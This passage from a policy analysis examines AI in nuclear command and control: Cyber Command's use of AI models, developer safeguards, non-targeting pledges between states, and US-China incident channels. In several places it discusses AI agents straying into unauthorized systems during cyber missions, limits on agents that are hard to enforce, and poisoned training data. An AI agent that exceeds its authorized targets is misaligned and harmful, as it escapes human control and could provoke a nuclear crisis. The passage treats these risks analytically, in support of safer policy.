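The periodic reviews Williams calls for may not keep up with advances in AI models. Models went from failing on AISI's hardened network to completing it within months, so a review that took two years could be out of date by the time it was finished. Governments could fix this by also reopening the relevant part of the review whenever a new model is introduced inside the boundary or attackers' models become much more capable.

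NTI's advice has changed. In 2018 it supported keeping machine learning out of nuclear systems, as Avin and Amadae did the next year. By 2025, Shaw and colleagues were arguing that modernization should emphasize innovation over replacing Cold War systems with newer versions. Reviews fit that position better than a ban does, and better than they fit a simple, isolated core, because a system that keeps changing needs constant review.

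### Cyber Command and foreign nuclear systems

The state's own hackers are the remaining problem. US Cyber Command received its first dedicated AI funding in 2026 and is using it to pilot commercial models for attack and defense, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Brigadier General Reid Novotny, its chief AI officer, said the command was building infrastructure that lets operators switch between models from any company, including open-source Chinese ones.

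"We would never unleash a human-out-of-the-loop tool," Novotny told Axios. He also said existing military rules, not new AI policies, govern which targets are off limits, and gave hospitals and schools as examples. The laws of war protect those places because they are civilian. An enemy's NC3 is a military target, so those rules alone would not put it off limits. Keeping Cyber Command out of it requires a political decision about escalation.

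President Trump's 2018 directive on military cyber operations is classified, so outsiders cannot tell from it whether an operation against foreign nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) needs the President's personal approval. Such operations should require his approval, because the commands that would propose them have reasons to want them and are not well placed to weigh how the other government would react if it found the intruder. Cyber Command values access, and Strategic Command would want to limit the damage from an enemy's missiles.

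A rule against entering foreign NC3 is also difficult to follow without knowing where that NC3 is. To list a rival's warning computers as forbidden targets, American intelligence has to identify them, which may require the kind of spying that the rule is supposed to prevent. Where systems are entangled, even a good list will have gaps. A more practical rule would require operators who found signs of a nuclear mission on a network to leave it alone and report it. Only the President or someone he had named could let them continue.

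Human approval does not guarantee that anyone will notice signs that a machine belongs to a nuclear system. If a person approves the start of an operation and an agent then moves through 200 machines overnight, the agent will probably encounter any nuclear system among them before the person does. Shanahan observes that enforcing limits on what agents do will be much harder than directing them toward a task. This is a reason to give an agent a short list of machines it may touch, with a separate program blocking the rest, rather than a list of machines to avoid.

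### What AI developers could do

A developer could forbid the use of its models against NC3 in its terms of service and train the models to refuse. It can enforce those terms only as far as it can see what the customer does, and on a classified network it may see nothing.

Relying on models to refuse operations against nuclear command systems has a different weakness, because command computers are rarely labeled as such. A model often could not distinguish a rival's warning center from any other military network. It also could not distinguish the user's own NC3 code from a copy of an opponent's when searching for flaws. If it refused to search either, it would prevent states from using machine learning to find flaws in their own NC3, which is one of its safest defensive uses.

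A military customer can also switch to another AI supplier. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities, and the company's dispute with the Pentagon had complicated the government's use of its newest models. Cyber Command responded by making sure it didn't depend on any one company. OpenAI was offering a competing cyber model, and Google had signed an agreement for classified work. Since open-weight models are only months behind the frontier on cyber skills, one company's refusal would cause a short delay at most.

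Developers have more influence over accidents. They can test whether a model stays within its assigned targets and report the failure rate to the customer. They can also build software that blocks connections outside an approved list and records everything the agent does. Cyber Command has its own reasons to want these features, so their adoption would not depend on a company persuading the Pentagon. A shared record would also help a government quickly determine whether one of its agents was behind an intrusion that another nuclear power has just reported.

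### Russia, China, Britain and France

What the other four governments are known to have promised concerns who decides on nuclear use, and says little about networks.

Britain and France joined the United States in a 2022 United Nations working paper that promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI. The same year, Britain's defence ministry said it would keep human political control of nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems, which leaves room for such use. Britain deploys its own warheads only on submarines, so it should find it easier than the United States does to list the systems that serve them. Neither Britain nor France is known to publish anything like section 499, the US law that sets out who must assess the command system and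 how often.

China agreed with the United States in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. It has published little detail about its rules on which networks its nuclear forces may use, or on whether its military hackers may enter American NC3. The network rules matter because of Acton's worry about shared systems, since China may see an advantage in leaving vague which networks its nuclear forces use.

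Russia joined neither statement. Its command system is about as sprawling as the American one, which suggests that its officials have similar difficulty deciding what belongs to it. Shanahan believes the line between nuclear and other systems is even more blurred in some nuclear-armed states than in the United States, but does not name them. Foreign governments must rely mostly on intelligence to infer how Russia and China handle these tasks, and some of that intelligence may come from the cyber operations that non-targeting is meant to stop.

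## Pledges between states not to attack nuclear command systems

A rule that kept Cyber Command out of foreign NC3 would bind only the United States, and a later President could drop it without telling anyone. A non-targeting pledge between governments could do more, because breaking it would have diplomatic consequences. Proposals for such a pledge go back more than ten years, but nuclear-armed states have left it out of their agreed texts on AI and nuclear weapons.

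### The 2025 framework

The Future of Life Institute's *Framework for Responsible Use of AI in the Nuclear Domain* (2025), written with the Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank in Mumbai, came out of talks on reducing nuclear risks. From January 2022 to December 2024, experts from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France held four roundtables in person and consulted their countries' disarmament ambassadors. The last meeting, in Geneva, included political leaders, military officials, AI specialists and academics. They took part as experts, so the framework does not bind their governments.

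Its section on "offensive AI" would have the five states promise not to use AI to falsify data about the readiness of nuclear forces, and not to create and spread poisoned datasets. They would also promise not to carry out cyberattacks on NC3 or on the channels governments use to talk in a crisis, and to avoid AI systems that might start a preemptive strike based on a prediction. Protecting the crisis channels makes sense because a government that receives a false warning may have no quicker way to correct it than to ask the other side.

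The wording does not settle whether the pledge covers attacks made without AI, or whether it covers spying. The sentence that introduces these promises covers only "AI applications", while the promise about cyberattacks does not mention AI, so a state could argue that it remained free to attack with tools that don't use AI. The introductory sentence also rules out "unauthorized access", which would include spying, but the promise refers only to attacks. Negotiators would have to settle both points before anyone could say what counts as a breach.

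The clause on poisoned data, such as doctored satellite images in which missile launchers are labeled "truck", would be harder still to apply. States have long used camouflage and decoys to deceive each other about their forces. If a model learns from pictures of a wooden missile, it is unclear whether the country that built the missile has poisoned the data. A state might also plant false files in its own network to mislead spies. The clause would need to distinguish these old practices from tampering with a rival's training data, but the framework does not do so.

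The framework contains two recommendations on air gaps. One would separate the launch command from the warning and decision-support systems. This differs from isolation because the gap would be inside a state's own NC3. A faulty or compromised warning model could then not send anything to the launch system, and a person would have to carry the decision across the gap. This would not help a President who believed the faulty warning, so the framework also recommends another source of input wherever a state uses AI to detect threats. The other air-gap recommendation is to keep crisis channels air-gapped. Neither would keep machine learning out of NC3, and the institute lists monitoring networks for intruders as a possible use of it there.

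### Earlier proposals

Other writers started from hacking in general. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, proposed in a 2014 paper that states agree not to intrude on one another's nuclear command systems by cyber means. Avin and Amadae's 2019 norm likewise covers attacks with or without trained models. NTI's *Reducing Cyber Risks to Nuclear Weapons* (2023) proposed that the United States and Russia refrain from interfering with nuclear weapons and related systems, including NC3 and warning systems. This proposal protects more systems than the others because it covers the weapons as well as the means of commanding them.

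### Why a state might want its rival's system to be secure

A state is safer when its rival's nuclear command system works, because the state is the most likely target of a launch made on a false warning or without proper orders. In most kinds of war, by contrast, a state gains when its enemy's communications fail. A rival that trusts its command system also has less reason to give local commanders launch authority, as many teams in the 2023 wargames planned to do. If nuclear war had already begun, the rival's leaders could stop it only if their orders still reached their forces.

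Every state wants others to stay out of its NC3, but a pledge needs more than that to last. If each state stays out only because the other does, both will be tempted to cheat, and the pledge will depend on detecting violations. A state has a reason to comply even when cheating would go undetected if it is better off staying out of its rival's NC3 whatever the rival does.

A simple calculation shows when restraint pays for itself. Let *p* be the chance of nuclear war with the rival over some period if the state stays out. Suppose that breaking in raises this chance to *p* + *d*, but also lets the state prevent a fraction *f* of the damage it would suffer in the war, by stopping some of the rival's launches. Breaking in lowers the expected damage only if

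(*p* + *d*)(1 − *f*) < *p*, which means that *d*/*p* < *f*/(1 − *f*)

If the chance of war starts at 1%, the limits are as follows.

| Share of the damage that access would prevent | Access backfires if it raises the chance of war above |
|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05% |
| 20% | 1.25% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 80% | 5% |

Between the United States and Russia, the share would be small, because each has so many warheads that a cyber operation would leave plenty able to launch. A very slight increase in the chance of war would then cancel the benefit, so even the slight increase that Gartzke and Lindsay claim would be enough. The calculation leaves out the value of intelligence, which favors breaking in, and the chance that the rival will respond in kind, which counts against it.

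Access to the command systems of a country with a few dozen missiles might prevent most of the damage those missiles could do, and a government could rationally accept a much higher risk of war to get that access. The argument that a pledge serves both sides is therefore weakest between unequal powers, where Gartzke and Lindsay expect cyber operations to be most dangerous.

### What states would have to give up

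In March 2017 *The New York Times* reported that President Obama had ordered the Pentagon three years earlier to step up cyber and electronic attacks on North Korea's missile program. A number of test launches failed in the following years, but poor engineering could also explain the failures, so outsiders cannot tell how much the attacks achieved.

To disable an enemy's missiles with a cyberattack, an attacker would almost certainly have to penetrate the missile systems in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats*. A government that wants this ability in war therefore has to break in during peacetime, which is when a pledge would have to hold. The same article describes Russia as acutely worried about cyber interference with its nuclear forces, and China's small arsenal as particularly easy to disable.

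A pledge could be worded to reduce its conflict with American sabotage of missiles. A missile on a test stand is not part of NC3, so a pledge limited to command systems would leave the United States free to sabotage missile parts. NTI's wider version would not, if it applied to North Korea. The United States could also make a pledge with Russia or China without including North Korea. That would be easier to negotiate, but it would not reduce the risk between the United States and North Korea, which worries Gartzke and Lindsay most.

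Some governments may prefer to rely on threats. According to a policy brief from Deep Cuts, an arms-control expert group, the 2018 Nuclear Posture Review counted non-nuclear attacks on American nuclear command or warning systems among the circumstances in which the United States might consider using nuclear weapons. That threat might deter an enemy from shutting down a warning network during a war, but it is much less believable as a response to a spy who copies a few files. *Protecting Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications Below the Threshold of Armed Conflict*, a paper by Matteucci for the Institute for Defense Analyses, advises against counting on deterrence because NC3 faces a growing range of threats too small to count as armed conflict. A pledge could at least apply to these threats.

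### Spying, shared networks and cheating

Because a target can rarely tell whether an intruder means to spy or to sabotage, a useful pledge would have to forbid breaking into nuclear command systems for any purpose. States would lose some intelligence, though they could still use satellites, intercepted signals and human sources. Some of this loss would also be bad for the rival, because a government that can see into its opponent's command system may be able to confirm that no launch is under way, and without that access it might believe a false alarm.

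If a pledge deterred spies more than attackers, it would also make any intrusion that a state discovered more alarming. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 intruders would enter a state's NC3 without a pledge, 95 of them to spy and five to prepare an attack. If the pledge deterred 76 of the spies but only one of the attackers, 23 intruders would remain, four of them preparing an attack. The chance that any one intruder was preparing an attack would rise from 5% to about 17%, above the roughly 9% at which the government in the earlier example had reason to put its forces on alert. To avoid such an alert, governments would need a quick way to explain an intrusion, especially one that nobody had ordered.

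Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces pose another problem, because a state cannot avoid a rival's nuclear systems if it does not know which they are. Each government could declare its own, but a precise list would help an attacker who ignored the pledge, and a government might declare its whole joint command network nuclear to protect its air force. Declaring only types of system, such as missile-warning satellites and launch-control links, would reveal less, but it would leave out most of the data centers and communications links that both forces use.

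The hardest objection to these pledges is that cheating would be difficult to detect. Satellites can photograph missile silos and inspectors can visit them, but nobody can count another country's hacking tools. The Future of Life Institute concedes that verification would be particularly difficult because algorithms are invisible. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) adds that states are reluctant to reveal what their AI can do, and that deep uncertainty about its military value makes them wary of limiting it.

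The victim can do some of the checking, however, because a breach of the pledge happens inside its own network. Intruders usually have to enter months or years before they need the access, which gives defenders many chances to find them. If defenders had a 30% chance of finding an intruder each year, and the years were independent, they would have an 83% chance over five years. The true figure would be lower, since an intruder who escapes one search will probably escape a similar one the next year. Defenders would still have to show who was responsible, and presenting their evidence would reveal how they found it.

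A state also loses fairly little by keeping this pledge while its rival cheats. If it stays out of its rival's NC3 while the rival breaks into its own, its defenses are as good as they would be without the pledge. It gives up only an option to attack, which between large nuclear powers may do more harm than good. By contrast, a state that destroyed its missiles while its rival secretly kept some would be weaker than before. The United States and Russia could therefore reasonably make a pledge they cannot verify, provided that neither relaxes its defenses because of it. An unverified pledge would do much less to reassure a frightened government, though, and reassurance is part of its purpose.

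### Whether to single out machine learning

Recent proposals often limit only what AI may do by itself, so humans could still order an AI-enabled attack on nuclear command systems. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published recommendations before the presidents of the United States and China met in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. Sisson argued that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Jiang proposed a red line against AI attacking nuclear command systems autonomously.

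| Operation against a rival's NC3 | Pledge that covers every means | Pledge that covers only machine learning | Rule that a human must decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers break in without trained models | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed |
| Hackers use a model to find a flaw, then break in | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
| An agent breaks in on a commander's order | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |
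| An agent strays in during another mission | Forbidden, if the pledge covers accidents | Forbidden, if the pledge covers accidents | Forbidden |

An intrusion into a state's nuclear command system matters to that state whatever tool the attacker used. A pledge limited to machine learning would be harder to verify than one covering all intrusions, because the target usually could not tell whether an attacker had used a trained model to find a flaw. States could also evade it by having a person type the last command.

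The case for singling out AI is mainly political. The New START treaty, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's review conference of the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty ended without an agreed document. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, suggests that concern about AI has created momentum that traditional arms control lacks, and that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may be easier to reach than other agreements in either field. Governments that refuse to give up hacking might still agree to control AI agents that could start a crisis neither side wanted.

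The two approaches could work together. A pledge against breaking into NC3 should cover every means of intrusion, because a narrower one would miss most of the danger. Rules specific to AI could address the new problems that agents raise, by limiting where states may release them and requiring states to report any that stray. If governments will accept only the AI rules for now, those would still reduce accidents, but governments should not describe them as a ban on attacking nuclear command systems.

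### What governments have agreed

| Date | Text or announcement | Who took part | Main commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Seoul summit on military AI | 60 countries, including the United States, Britain and France | Human control where AI meets NC3 |
| November 2024 | Presidents' statement | United States and China | Human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons |
| December 2025 | UN General Assembly resolution 80/23 | 118 states in favor, nine against, 44 abstaining | Human control and oversight of NC3 |
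| September 2026 | Summit announcements | United States and China | A dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents |
| November 2026 | Shenzhen declaration | United States, China and Russia | Talks on nuclear risks, with no timetable |

None of these would stop a state from breaking into another's NC3, and the promises of human control cover only a state's own weapons. The Seoul text refers to AI in command systems generally, while the American and Chinese presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which leaves out the warnings and advice that lead up to it. Lora Saalman of SIPRI, quoted by The Straits Times, regarded the presidents' 2024 statement as an important point of agreement, but wrote that both countries showed signs of integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems.

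The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution proposed by Mexico, demands that humans keep control and oversight of NC3 and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying how they will do so. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the resolution was the General Assembly's first attempt to deal with AI in nuclear command. It mentions hacking only in the preamble, which lists "intrusion" among the technical limitations of AI. A state that kept AI away from its own nuclear weapons could therefore regularly hack other states' command systems and still meet every demand in the resolution.

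The vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions. Every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). France voted against it in committee, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, although the resolution takes note of France's long-standing promise of human control. The United States had objected to a related resolution on military AI on the grounds that it was a step toward global governance of the technology. Some nuclear powers seem to object more to the forum than to the principle, so the General Assembly is an unlikely place to negotiate a pledge on cyber operations.

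The resolution put the subject on the Assembly's agenda for 2026. Early that December, 75 states at the first review conference of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep their weapons under full human control and warned about AI in command systems. All nine countries with nuclear weapons stayed away, according to ETV Bharat's *అణ్వాయుధాలు ఏఐ నియంత్రణలో వద్దు* (2026).

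### The American and Chinese incident channel

Talks between Washington and Beijing have gone further, but on a different problem. After the September summit, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using President Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting incidents. The Chinese government announced an "AI Dialogue" and an AI incident channel, according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Neither statement defines an incident. War on the Rocks notes that these arrangements have no enforcement or verification, and treats them as confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps to make rivals more transparent to each other.

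The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963 and agreed in 1987 to create Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, through which the two governments exchange notices. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended the centers' work to cyber incidents. President Obama used the hotline in October 2016 to warn President Putin about interference in the American election. A channel built for nuclear crises can therefore carry messages about hacking. But the 2016 message was a complaint, and a government would find it much harder to admit that one of its own agents had broken into a nuclear system.

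Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University doubts that China would use such a channel quickly. During the dispute over a Chinese balloon in February 2023, Chinese officials did not answer American calls. She said in *War on the Rocks* in January 2026 that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leadership has decided on a response, which may take days. American officers might have only minutes to judge an intrusion into a warning center.

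The United States and China have since made some progress. Their defense officials held the first meeting of a working group on crisis communication in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue had begun. He said the two governments were still establishing the incident channel.

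Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November and reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought. They also promised to talk about nuclear risks, but Putin said nobody would be forced to comply, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Newsbomb's *«Ένας πυρηνικός πόλεμος δεν πρέπει να διεξαχθεί»* (2026), which prints the declaration, notes that it does not mention AI. The next day Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Even if both leaders understood the agreement the same way, it would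 permit a cyberattack on NC3 ordered by a person.

The incident channel could still help with agents that stray. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, suggests an agent's unauthorized access to computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use it. Sisson adds that an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders. Triolo thinks both governments would first have to require their AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on how serious an incident must be before one government tells the other. The reporting rules matter because a government cannot warn its rival about an intrusion it has not heard of.
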